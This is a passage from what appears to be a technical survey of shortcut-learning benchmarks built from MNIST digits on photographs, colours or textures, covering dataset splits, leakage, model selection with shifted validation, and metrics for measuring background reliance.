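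A classifier that uses only the background can therefore remove about 87% of the initial loss. To reduce the remaining 0.31, it has to learn something else. At a strength of 1.0, the background alone could remove all of the loss.

That pressure need not make a network learn the digit rule, because the network can memorise the exceptions instead. Shah and colleagues found something like this in artificial data. One input coordinate was a simple cue that could predict the label 95% of the time. Each of the other coordinates was fully predictive but more complex, with the two classes lying in seven alternating bands. The networks relied only on the simple cue and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, even after a search over four training settings. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, well above the 95% possible with that cue alone, so they had probably memorised most of the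 exceptions without learning the underlying rule. When the simple cue was removed, networks of the same sizes used the complex coordinates and reached 100% accuracy on new data. A handwritten digit may be much easier to learn than seven alternating bands, so 5% of counterexamples could be more effective at making a network learn the rule in a digit benchmark.

Papers define the strength of a partial link in different ways. A program might use the digit's matching set of backgrounds with probability 0.95 and otherwise pick from all ten sets at random. Some of the random picks also match, so the true strength, meaning the share of images whose background matches the digit, is 0.955. The difference is larger at low settings. With this method, a setting of 0 gives a true strength of 0.1, at which the background carries no information about the digit. A true strength of 0 does carry information,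 because the background rules out one digit.

Bakker's program keeps the background sets separate by default, but it can also weaken the link by letting them overlap. If 3s and 8s appear equally often on a photograph, a classifier that uses only the background can be right on at most half the images with that photograph. When a fraction *q* of all training images have a background shared in this way by two classes, the classifier's accuracy is at most 1 − *q*/2. An overlap of 10% therefore gives the same 95% limit as a strength of 0.95, but only the shared photographs are ambiguous, and the others still predict the label perfectly.

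### Giving noise a class-specific pattern

In the *mnist+context dataset*, the noise behind the digits has no stated connection to the label. To create one, a dataset maker could generate N noise images for each digit class and reuse them like photographs. This would be an instance-level link, and it would be very easy to learn at N = 1, since a few pixels would distinguish ten fixed noise images.

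For a category-level link, the program would generate fresh noise for every image and vary one of its properties with the label, such as its brightness or the coarseness of its grain. It could also add a faint fixed pattern:

background pixel = noise + *a* × *t*

where *t* is +1 or −1 at each position, in an arrangement specific to the digit class, and *a* sets how visible the pattern is. Suppose the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A classifier that multiplies each of 600 background pixels by its *t* and adds the results gets a signal of 600*a* and a random error of about 24.5σ. With *a* = 0.2σ the signal is 120σ, nearly five times the error, although the pattern hardly shows in any single pixel. The maker can therefore make the cue easier or harder to learn while keeping the strength at 1.0, and can test on noise that no network has seen.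 The pattern has to stay behind the digit, because otherwise it would change the strokes as well.

### Colours, textures and corner patches

Many benchmarks use a cue simpler than a photograph. The best known is Colored MNIST, by Arjovsky and colleagues, which puts the cue in the foreground by colouring the digit itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how it is built. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other, and 25% of the labels are then flipped at random. Each label has its own colour, red or green, but some images get the opposite colour. There are two training groups of 30,000 images each, and the proportion with the opposite colour is 20% in one and 10% in the other. In the 10,000 test images, it is 90%.

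The flipped labels make this a different problem from the Delft one. The digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, while colour predicts it 80% or 90% of the time in training. Because colour is the better predictor, the most accurate rule on the training data follows colour whenever the two disagree. That rule scores 10% on the test, where a perfect classifier that ignores colour would score 75%. D'Amour and colleagues would call this a structural failure, whereas the Delft data are underspecified. Methods designed for Colored MNIST have to compare the two training groups to detect that colour is unreliable, and a Delft training set has no such groups.

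Biased MNIST colours the background instead, with one colour for each of the ten digits and a chosen share of exceptions. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, also colour the background, but they describe the link by its correlation with the label, which is 0.87 and 0.75 in their two training groups and −0.11 in the test data. Correlation is on a different scale from shortcut strength. With two equally common labels and two equally common colours, a correlation of 0 corresponds to a strength of 0.5, and a correlation of 0.8 to a strength of 0.9. The images alone don't determine which cue a classifier should use, since, as Bao and colleagues point out, the shape of the digit would be the misleading cue if the task were to name the colour.

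In *Encouraging Intra-Class Diversity Through a Reverse Contrastive Loss for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues (2021) gave every training digit the colour of its class, so the link between colour and label had a strength of 1.0. All the test digits shared one colour, which removed the cue rather than scrambling it. They used the benchmark to evaluate methods meant to find less obvious patterns and concluded that the problem was largely unsolved.

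*Wildlife MNIST* (2023), a published version of a dataset that Sauer and Geiger used in 2021, has textures in place of flat colours. In one version, all the digits of a class share a foreground texture and a background texture. In the other, digit, foreground and background vary at random, with ten options for each. A network trained on the first version could fail on the second because it relied on either texture, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't show that it relied on the background. Each image in the second version has separate labels for the digit, the foreground texture and the background texture, so a researcher can check which of the three the predictions match.

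*Decoy-MNIST*, from Ross and colleagues (2017), adds a small grey patch in a corner of each image. The patch's shade depends on the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. The patch doesn't cover the digit's strokes, so the test images are as legible as the training images. But a single shade of grey is a very easy cue, and whether a network relies on it might not predict whether the network would rely on a photographic background.

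### Why the digit wins when the images sit side by side

When trained on the stacked images of Shah and colleagues, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 all used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Replacing the photographs had no visible effect even on the scores behind the predicted labels, so a network could be highly confident when the vehicle half of the image matched the other label. The photographs were still informative, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to tell the automobiles from the trucks without the digits.

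*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended the design to collages of four blocks. Each collage contains an MNIST digit, an SVHN house number, a Fashion-MNIST item and a CIFAR-10 photograph. According to the *Collages dataset* description, the two classes are 0 and 1 for both kinds of digit, pullover and coat for Fashion-MNIST, and automobile and truck for CIFAR-10. The 51,200 training collages are grey and reduced in resolution, and each of their four blocks predicts the label perfectly. There are also four test sets of 10,240 collages each. In each set, one block still predicts the label and the other three are randomised.

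Teney and colleagues first trained a small fully connected network on each block's cue, with the other three randomised. They then trained 32 networks, differing only in their random seeds, on the full collages and recorded the best score on each test set, where guessing gives 50%.

| Block that keeps its link | Accuracy when trained on that cue alone | Best of 32 networks trained on all four cues |
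|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| SVHN | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 50.1% |

The networks could have learned from any of the blocks but used only the easiest. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the best scores on the three neglected blocks only to 52.9–54.9%. Teney and colleagues then trained groups of networks with a penalty for responding to the same parts of the image. With 96 networks, the best scores rose to 84.7% on SVHN, 71.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, usually from different networks. This showed that the same kind of network could learn patterns from the collages that ordinary training had missed. Choosing among the 96 still requires information from outside the training set, such as a few images in which the cues disagree.

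*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) extends the side-by-side design to ten classes by matching each digit to a CIFAR-10 category. Its tests replace one half with an average image, which removes the information in that half. The random replacement that Shah and colleagues used often makes that half misleading instead.

The Delft networks did the reverse at small N because networks in both studies learned the easier cue, which was the digit in Shah and colleagues' data and the photograph in the Delft data. Shah and colleagues built 50,000 training images from about 5,000 automobiles and 5,000 trucks, so each photograph appears only about five times, and the network has to find what separates two similar kinds of vehicle. To use the digit, it only has to tell a 0 from a 1, one of the easiest pairs in MNIST. In the Delft data at N = 1,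 the same photograph appears 5,421 times, while using the digits means separating ten classes.

Theory and later experiments suggest why networks neglect the harder cue. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a simplified dataset, gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer puts nearly all the weight on the simple coordinate and leaves the weights on the complex one close to their starting values. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) argues that a network effectively loses its other features once simple ones classify the training set perfectly, and reports some support for this on stacked MNIST and CIFAR images. Networks do use the photograph when the digit is not enough to determine the class. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), the digit only narrowed the answer to a group of CIFAR-10 classes, and the trained network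 behaved like a decision tree, using the digit to select the group and the photograph to select the class within it.

"Easier to learn" explains these results only if we can measure ease without looking at which cue the network ended up using. Shah and colleagues count the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the cue allows. This works for artificial coordinates, where a single cut-off needs one piece and seven alternating bands need six, but nobody can readily count the pieces for a photograph. Teney and colleagues train on each cue alone, which is more practical. For digits over photographs, this would mean training one network on the digits without backgrounds and another on the bare backgrounds. Both might eventually reach nearly 100% accuracy, so the useful comparison is how many training steps each takes.

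## Keeping training, validation and test images apart

The digits, the photographs and the pairing between them can each carry over from training to testing. Researchers have to control all three separately, because some tests for reliance on the background reuse the training photographs on purpose. In an ordinary benchmark, they only have to keep the test images out of training.

| Test | Digits | Background images | Pairing | Question |
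|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | New | From training | From training | Has the network learned the training task, by whatever cue? |
| Seen-shuffle | New | From training | New | Does it follow a familiar background that belongs to another digit? |
| Unseen-background | New | New | New, with no link to the label | Can it read digits when the cue is gone and the scenery is unfamiliar? |
| Digit-only | New | None | None | Are the digits legible by themselves? |

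Every row uses digits that were not in the training set. If a test reused training digits, a network could classify them correctly by memorising particular strokes, and its error rate would be too low. The digit-only test also needs a second network, trained on the same digits as the first but without backgrounds.

Hidayat runs all four tests. Nouwens runs only the in-distribution and unseen-background tests.

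A network that reads only the background will score differently depending on how the pairing is rearranged. If the program picks one of the ten background sets at random for each test image, the network will be right 10% of the time. If it picks only from the nine wrong sets, the network will always be wrong. If it randomly permutes the ten sets, one digit keeps its own set on average, but about 37% of permutations move every digit, so the network's accuracy could be 0%, 10%, 20% or more depending on the draw. Hidayat permutes the sets but doesn't say in the thesis whether any digit keeps its own, though describing the result as systematically misleading suggests that none does. A single permutation also tests at most ten of the 90 possible mismatches. Picking from all nine wrong sets for each image avoids both problems.

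### Split first, compose afterwards

Three steps, in this order, prevent most leaks:

1. Divide the digits into training, validation and test digits before any of them has a background.
2. Draw the photographs for the training sets, and put aside separate pools of photographs for the unseen-background validation and test images.
3. Pair digits with photographs within each part, and record which digit and which photograph went into every image.

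Splitting the images after the digits have been pasted on puts the same photographs in both the training and test sets. Suppose someone makes 54,210 composites at N = 64, shuffles them and keeps a fifth for testing. Each photograph is behind about 85 digits, so practically every photograph in the test set also appears in training, behind the same digit class. The test is therefore in-distribution, and a network that uses only the background could score nearly 100%.

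Digits can also leak between sets if the maker uses each one more than once. *affNIST*, a 2013 dataset of shifted and distorted MNIST digits, has 32 versions of each original. After a random 80/20 split of the finished images, a typical test image would have about 25 other versions of the same original in the training set. The maker avoided this by dividing the originals into 50,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing before distorting them. Each image also comes with the index of its original, so anyone can check the split.

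*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) corrects a similar fault in Rotated MNIST, where each angle of rotation is a separate domain. The usual version uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as leaking test data, so they divided all the MNIST digits among the angles.

The second step matters because a program that picks "new" photographs from the whole collection can pick one already used for training. At N = 8, this would happen about once in 625 picks from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. If the training sets used all 50,000, no unseen photographs would be left. Hidayat's program reserves the held-out pool when it generates the dataset and never uses it for training or in-distribution testing.

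### Shared photographs in the 2007 datasets

Larochelle and colleagues don't report reserving any of their 20 source photographs for testing. With 10,000 training images, each photograph supplies about 500 training patches. They don't give the photographs' dimensions, but if each were 500 by 500 pixels, a 28-by-28 test patch would overlap about six training patches on average.

With nuisance backgrounds, this leak can't create a shortcut, but the error rates only measure how well each classifier recognized digits on photographs also used in training. The rates may be too low for digits on new photographs. To test on new photographs, one could cut the training patches from 14 of the photographs, the validation patches from three others and the test patches from the last three.

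The digits in these datasets are also hard to trace. MNIST's official test set has only 10,000 digits, so the 50,000 test images in each dataset must include official training digits or use some digits more than once. Larochelle and colleagues describe a loop that picks a digit, alters it, adds it to the new dataset and repeats. They don't say whether the same digit could appear in both the training and test sets.

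### Near-duplicate photographs in CIFAR-10

Separate pools can still contain photographs of the same scene. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 for such cases. They trained a small network on the photographs, used its internal features to find the closest training photograph for each test photograph, and inspected the pairs by eye, starting with the closest. They stopped after 20 pairs in a row showed different scenes. Of the 10,000 test photographs, 286 had a duplicate in the training set and another 39 had one within the test set. None of the duplicates were exact copies, and most came from the same camera shot with a change of colour, position or scale.

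The number of duplicates depends on the definition of a duplicate. Barz and Denzler cite an earlier estimate by Recht and colleagues that 8% of the test photographs have duplicates in the training set. *Datamodels* (2022) used a slightly different criterion, asking crowd workers to pick out photographs of exactly the same object.

When the task is to classify the photographs, duplicates make the test too easy. A ResNet-110 network made no errors on the duplicated photographs, compared with an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. In an unseen-background test, duplicates would tend to make the test harder. Each photograph goes behind a random digit, so the digit paired with a training photograph is the wrong answer for its near-copy nine times out of ten.

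Duplicates have a negligible effect when N is small. If each of the 286 duplicated test photographs has one counterpart among the 50,000 training photographs, the expected number of test photographs that match a background is about 0.5 at N = 8, with 80 backgrounds, and about 4 at N = 64, out of 10,000. Duplicates matter more in benchmarks that use the whole training set as backgrounds, because nearly 3% of the supposedly new photographs would have a counterpart that the classifier saw in training.

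Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated test photographs with new ones and released the result as ciFAIR-10, which is a convenient pool for the unseen-background test. They didn't search for duplicates within the training set, so their list doesn't show which images are duplicated between the training backgrounds and the held-out pool when both come from that set.

### Writers in MNIST

MNIST's training and test sets have no writers in common, but a validation set taken from the training digits usually shares writers with the digits left for training. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced every MNIST digit to its writer by reconstructing the dataset from the larger NIST collection it came from. In the training set, 250 high-school students wrote about 29,000 of the digits, or about 116 each, and the file stores these digits in random order. If a researcher picks 10,000 of the 60,000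 training digits at random for validation, an average of about 97 digits from each student remain in training. The validation score therefore measures accuracy on new digits by writers whose handwriting is already in the training data.

Taking the last 10,000 images of the file only partly solves this. The Census Bureau employees' digits are grouped by writer, so most of the employees in that block don't appear earlier in the file, but the students do.

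The two halves of the test file come from different groups of writers, so someone who cuts it in half to get a validation set will tune on one group and test on the other. Published accounts disagree about which group comes first. LeCun and colleagues describe the first 5,000 digits as cleaner and easier. Yadav and Bottou found that students wrote the first 5,001 and that just 48 Census employees wrote the remaining 4,999, which are very clean. Yadav and Bottou are probably right, because they matched individual digits to their sources.

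Having the same writers in the training and test images probably matters much less than the background, since LeNet-5 classifies plain digits by new writers almost perfectly. Separating writers is still worthwhile when comparing networks that both classify the digits well, because their accuracy may differ by only a percentage point or two.

### Whether validation images should keep the shortcut

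Model selection means choosing a learning rate, a loss function, a number of epochs and often a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the network. Researchers usually pick whatever does best on a validation set, so on a confounded benchmark the choice depends on whether the validation images keep the link between background and label.

Suppose one setting produces a network that uses only the background, and another produces a network that uses only the digit and has 1% error. On validation images that keep the link between digit and background, the first network is 100% accurate and the second 99%. On validation images that put digits on the wrong backgrounds, the first network's accuracy falls to 0%, while the second's stays at 99%.

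Using the second validation set, with its shuffled backgrounds, reveals that the background will be misleading at test time. If a training method is meant to find the digit without being told which cue is misleading, choosing its settings on this set gives it that information. Using new digits and new photographs for validation doesn't prevent this, because the new images still reveal the kind of change to expect at test time.

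No selection rule always works without such information, either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. If two checkpoints give different answers for an image, one possible test distribution consists only of that image labelled with the first checkpoint's answer, and another consists only of that image labelled with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those data can pick the better checkpoint every time. Preferring a checkpoint that reads the digit therefore requires an assumption about the task.

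The proof allows any test distribution, so a rule could still do well on the changes that occur in practice. Liu and colleagues propose a rule that considers only checkpoints within 0.5 points of the best validation accuracy and picks the one with the most reliable probabilities. Across 360 training runs, it changed test accuracy by an average of +0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. They didn't test it on pasted digits, where the 0.5-point cutoff could make it fail. In the example above, the rule would discard the digit reader because its validation accuracy is a full point below the background reader's.

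### What the choice did to Colored MNIST

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much model selection affects published comparisons. They studied domain generalisation, in which a network trains on several domains and then faces a new one. Their testbed, DomainBed, applies nine training methods to seven datasets, with 20 random settings for each combination of method and test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total, and compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings:

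- Training-domain validation uses held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation removes one training domain at a time, trains on the others and tests on the one removed.
- Test-domain validation uses images from the test domain itself. They call this the oracle method and don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark. They allowed it only 20 looks at the test domain, one per setting, and no choice of checkpoint.

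The accuracies below are percentages averaged over test domains, for ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) and for invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced alongside Colored MNIST. IRM is designed to learn features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain.

| How the settings were chosen | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
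|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM is 11.7 points ahead when settings are chosen using images from the test domain, but has no advantage when they are chosen using images from the training domains. So at least some IRM settings produce a network that relies less on colour, but validation on the training domains doesn't identify them. IRM's advantage therefore depends on whether the user can get validation images in which the colours are misleading.

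*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures possible leakage as the gain in accuracy from selecting a model on the test domain instead of the training domains. On Colored MNIST, this gain is 18.4 points for IRM and 6.5 for ordinary training, so it would be very unfair to compare one method selected on the test domain with another selected on the training domains. The paper recommends using several test domains, because it is harder to fit the settings to all of them at once.

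Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They also conclude that researchers should label oracle results as such and limit access to the test domain. These recommendations apply to pasted-digit benchmarks with little change.

Many later methods still depend on shifted validation data. They group images by label and cue, such as 3s on the photographs used for 7s, and report the accuracy of the worst group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods that train without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how the methods would perform for someone without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates methods by whether they need group labels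 for training, only for validation, or not at all. It tunes its own method on an estimate of worst-group accuracy.

### Compromises between the two

A real validation set often contains only a few counterexamples, images in which the shortcut fails. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods under this condition, with little data and a very strong correlation that persisted in the validation images. They found that having so few counterexamples made model selection unreliable. They also argue that earlier evaluations, which often had plenty of counterexamples for validation, overestimate how well the methods would work in practice.

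At a shortcut strength of 0.95, a validation set of 1,000 pasted digits has about 50 images with a mismatched background, or five per digit. An accuracy near 50% measured on 50 images has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the best of 20 settings may have scored highest by chance.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) uses a separate validation domain in which the misleading correlation is weaker than in training but stronger than in the test. For pasted digits, this could mean a shortcut strength of 1.0 in training, 0.5 in validation and 0.1 in the test. However, a classifier that relies on the background would score 50% on that validation set, and one that relies on the digit would score about 99%, so the set would distinguish them nearly as well as one with fully shuffled backgrounds.

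Validation can also use only the training photographs. With eight photographs per digit, a researcher could train on seven and validate on new digits pasted onto the eighth. A network that had memorised the seven would do badly on the eighth because it wasn't trained on it. This is leave-one-domain-out validation, with photographs as the domains. It is impossible with only one photograph per digit (N = 1), and it assumes that the researcher can tell which part of the image is background.

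The evidence for that kind of validation on other datasets is weak. It did no better than ordinary validation in DomainBed, and much worse on Colored MNIST. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tried to improve on it by developing a selection rule on two datasets with visible test results, then freezing the rule and applying it to two new datasets. From 64 settings, the rule keeps the 16 with the best ordinary validation scores and picks the one that does best, and most consistently, on left-out domains. Over 14 test domains it beat ordinary validation by 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, although every setting it chose had scored higher on the left-out domains than the one ordinary validation chose. One explanation Zaveri considers is that leaving out a domain also changes the training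 task, since the network learns from fewer domains. Training on seven photographs instead of eight would also change the task.

Shifted validation can also fail in other ways. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested networks on new combinations of familiar attributes. Model selection by accuracy on one withheld combination usually worked less well than selection by ordinary validation accuracy, which averaged 9.26 points below the oracle. One combination may have been too narrow a sample. A validation set containing only 3s on the 7s' photographs would be narrow in the same way.

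The right validation set depends on what a paper claims about its method. Ordinary validation suits a method meant to work without knowledge of the shortcut. It may select badly, but users who don't know the shortcut would have nothing better. Shuffled validation suits a method meant for people who know the shortcut and can collect counterexamples. A paper can report both, as long as every method compared gets the same number of tries.

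### A loss function chosen on the shifted test

Hidayat's thesis describes no validation set. It compares two loss functions, squared error and cross-entropy, on the seen-shuffle test. With N = 8, a single LeNet-5 trained with squared error was 33.1 points more accurate than one trained with cross-entropy, and Hidayat cites this result as the reason for using squared error by default in the main experiments. Those experiments use the same test to check whether averaging the predictions of several networks reduces reliance on the background.

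The gain from using eight networks instead of one depended heavily on the loss. At N = 8, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.4% with squared error, but the reported differences between the losses imply that it went from about 38% to about 37% with cross-entropy. The largest gain with cross-entropy at any N was 5.3 points. Hidayat reports both losses and warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the choice. But the 17.1-point gain in the abstract was measured on the same test used to choose the setting, so a new experiment with the loss fixed in advance might find a smaller one.

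Hidayat also leaves out runs of the larger networks that scored below 90% accuracy on the in-distribution test set. This uses the in-distribution test set as if it were a validation set, though it doesn't use the shifted test set.

Nouwens trained every network with the same settings, so no method was tuned more than another. But the thesis compares several versions of an added layer that rescales the pixels, and the version that did best on black digits was not the one that did best on white digits. Without a validation set, the only way to pick a version for a new digit colour is to look at the results of the unseen-background test.

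### A split plan for N = 8

The following plan uses only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ciFAIR-10. The digit counts are the same for every class.

| Set | Digits per class | Images | Photographs | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4,000 | 40,000 | 80 from the CIFAR-10 training set, 8 per class | Own set |
| Ordinary validation | 400 | 4,000 | The same 80 | Own set |
| Shuffled validation | 400 others | 4,000 | The same 80 | Sets 1 to 4 places along |
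| New-background validation | The same 400 as for shuffled validation | 4,000 | 1,000 others from the CIFAR-10 training set | Random |
| In-distribution test | 892 | 8,920 | The 80 training photographs | Own set |
| Seen-shuffle test | The same 892 | 8,920 | The 80 training photographs | Sets 5 to 9 places along |
| Unseen-background test | The same 892 | 8,920 | 8,920 from the ciFAIR-10 test set | Random |
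| Digit-only test | The same 892 | 8,920 | None | None |

The training and validation digits come from MNIST's training set, whose smallest class has 5,421 digits. The plan uses only 4,800 per class, which leaves enough spare to keep each writer's digits in a single part, using the writer labels that Yadav and Bottou published. About 50 writers should be enough for each group of 400 digits per class, and the training and validation sets should each include both students and Census employees. The test digits come from the official test set, whose smallest class has 892. All four tests use the same digits, so differences between their scores can't come from one test having harder handwriting.

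"Places along" refers to the digits in order, with 0 following 9. In shuffled validation, a 3 appears on photographs from the sets for 4, 5, 6 and 7, and in the final test on those for 8, 9, 0, 1 and 2. Across all ten digits, the two splits cover each of the 90 mismatches once. Someone who tunes on the shuffled validation images still learns that backgrounds can mislead, but can't tune to the particular mismatches in the final test.

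The researcher tries the same number of settings for each method, say 20, and selects the one with the best accuracy on ordinary validation and the one with the best average over the shuffled and new-background sets. Many settings will tie near 100% on ordinary validation, so the researcher needs to choose a tie-break rule before starting. Zaveri prefers the setting nearest the middle of the search range. Because 80 photographs are a small sample, it is also better to tune on one or two draws of the background sets and run the final test on several fresh draws, retraining with the chosen settings each time.

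The researcher writes down the loss, the settings, the number of runs and the comparisons to make, and only then runs the four final tests, once. Reusing a shifted test reveals which cue to avoid, which had a much larger effect on Colored MNIST than ordinary test-set reuse has had on MNIST. Ordinary reuse only fits a classifier to the quirks of particular digits. Thousands of papers have reused MNIST's test set, but when Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers had never distributed, they found that error rates were slightly higher and the ranking of classifiers largely held. If a bug or a new idea makes a second round necessary, the researcher can make new test images from these reconstructed digits, new photographs and a fresh draw of the background sets.

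## Calculating reliance from error gaps

Each of the four tests produces an error rate, but none of these rates measures reliance on the background by itself. A network that gets 30% of seen-shuffle images wrong may be following the backgrounds, or it may just be bad at reading digits. The error gap helps to separate these by subtracting the errors the network makes when the background still agrees with the label:

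shuffle gap = E(seen-shuffle) − E(in-distribution)

unseen gap = E(unseen-background) − E(in-distribution)

where E is the error rate on the named test. In Nouwens's experiment with one photograph per digit, for example, the unseen gap was about 85 percentage points. A difference works better here than a ratio. In-distribution error is often close to zero on a confounded benchmark, and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would double the ratio although nothing important had changed.

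A gap counts the extra errors without showing what the network predicted instead. If a network labels a 3 on one of the 7s' photographs as a 7, that is much better evidence of reliance than if it answers 8. Hidayat therefore also reports the background-follow rate on the seen-shuffle test:

follow rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ŷᵢ* = *bᵢ*]

Here *ŷᵢ* is the predicted label for image *i*, *bᵢ* is the digit class whose background set its photograph came from, and *n* is the number of images. The unseen-background test has no follow rate because its photographs don't belong to any digit's set.

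Delzer and Bender complain that the communities working on this problem use different vocabularies, and the metrics also have several names. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on mismatched images "conflict accuracy" and the follow rate "texture-choice rate". Their cue is a texture laid over a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the texture matches the object's class with a chosen probability. In one experiment, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on raw pixels and on the features of six unchanged pretrained networks.

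In that experiment, the texture carries no information about the object, because there are ten classes and the match probability is 0.1. The probes got 43.1% of the mismatched images wrong and chose the texture's class on 4.9% (the follow rate), which is 11% of the errors. Choosing at random among the nine wrong classes would also give 11%. The follow rate therefore rises with the error rate even in a network that ignores the background, so a low follow rate is hard to interpret without comparing it with a ninth of the error rate.

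Real errors don't spread evenly. A network might predict 7 too often on any background. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, accounts for this by comparing how often the model predicts the cue's label when the cue is present but wrong with how often it does so when the cue is absent. For digits, one could compare how often the network labels other digits as 7 on the 7s' photographs and on new photographs.

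### Controls and worst-group accuracy

The digit-only control estimates how many errors would remain without any background. In Hidayat's experiments, LeNet-5 reached about 94% accuracy on digits alone, even at N = 1. The digits are legible enough for a network to do well, so poor legibility does not explain the much larger accuracy losses at small N.

But an error rate of 6% is still well above LeNet-5's rate of about 1% on ordinary MNIST, and Hidayat doesn't explain the difference. The training settings and the hard silhouette, which discards the grey levels, may both contribute. Hidayat calls the control an approximate ceiling, which seems right, since a photograph can also hide part of a digit. A network trained on randomly assigned photographs gives a more realistic ceiling because it has to find the digit among the same clutter.

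A background-only control can mean two different experiments. One trains a new network on the photographs without digits, to check that a low follow rate in the main experiment isn't just because the network can't learn the cue. The other shows the network under test its training photographs without digits and counts how often it predicts the digit linked to each photograph.

Park and colleagues ran a version of the latter, mixing 10% of a blurred, low-contrast object image with 90% texture. Probes trained with a perfectly predictive texture chose the texture's class 83.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for probes trained with an uninformative texture. Pasted digits allow a cleaner version because the benchmark's maker still has the original photograph and can test the network on it without a digit. But the network must output a digit even when there is none, so its answer may depend on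 a photograph that it would ignore if a digit were present.

Worst-group accuracy looks for the combination on which the network does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over (*y*, *b*) of A(*y*, *b*)

where A(*y*, *b*) is the accuracy on images of digit *y* with a photograph from set *b*. It is common on Waterbirds, whose images form four groups, two in the majority and two in the minority, as *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) describes. Ten digits and ten background sets make 100 groups, 90 of them mismatched. An average over all 90 could hide a network that fails only when a 3 appears on the 7s' photographs.

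With so many groups, worst-group accuracy also partly reflects chance. The seen-shuffle test in the split plan for N = 8 has 50 mismatched groups of about 178 images each. If a network's true accuracy were 90% in every group, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the lowest of the 50 would be near 85%. A paper that reports worst-group accuracy on digits should therefore also report the group sizes, or pool the groups into a few larger ones.

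### What three idealised classifiers would score

Three imaginary classifiers make the metrics easier to interpret. The digit reader always identifies the digit correctly. The background reader returns the digit linked to the photograph and guesses when it doesn't recognise the photograph. The half-and-half mixture behaves like one or the other, chosen at random with equal probability for each image. All figures are percentages.

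| Measure | Digit reader | Background reader | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seen-shuffle accuracy, no image keeps its own class's background | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Seen-shuffle accuracy, backgrounds redrawn at random | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Unseen-background accuracy | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Follow rate, no image keeps its own class's background | 0 | 100 | 50 |
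| Follow rate, backgrounds redrawn at random | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Worst-group accuracy on seen backgrounds | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Answers matching a bare training photograph | 10 | 100 | 55 |

The digit-only control would be near 100% in all three cases, because it comes from a separate network and doesn't depend on what the tested network has learned.

Redrawing the backgrounds at random raises the digit reader's follow rate to 10%, because the digit and the background then point to the same answer on about a tenth of the images. Calling the share of such images *k* and the share of decisions that depend on the background *r*, the mixture gives

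shuffle gap = *r*(1 − *k*)

follow rate = *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*

With *r* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.1, these come to 45 points and 55%. Two papers that shuffle backgrounds differently can report different gaps for the same network, so each needs to state *k* or exclude images that kept their own class's background. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it scores the matched and mismatched groups separately.

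Real networks add up evidence from the whole image rather than choosing at random, so *r* is at best a convenient summary of the result. Combining the error rate and the follow rate in one score counts the same mistakes twice. Park and colleagues compute such a score but base no conclusions on it because its terms overlap.

### A missing cue and a misleading one

The shuffle gap is a better measure of reliance than the unseen gap. New photographs lack the cue and are also unfamiliar, so the unseen gap doesn't isolate the errors caused by losing the cue. In the seen-shuffle test, every photograph is familiar and only its pairing with the digit is new.

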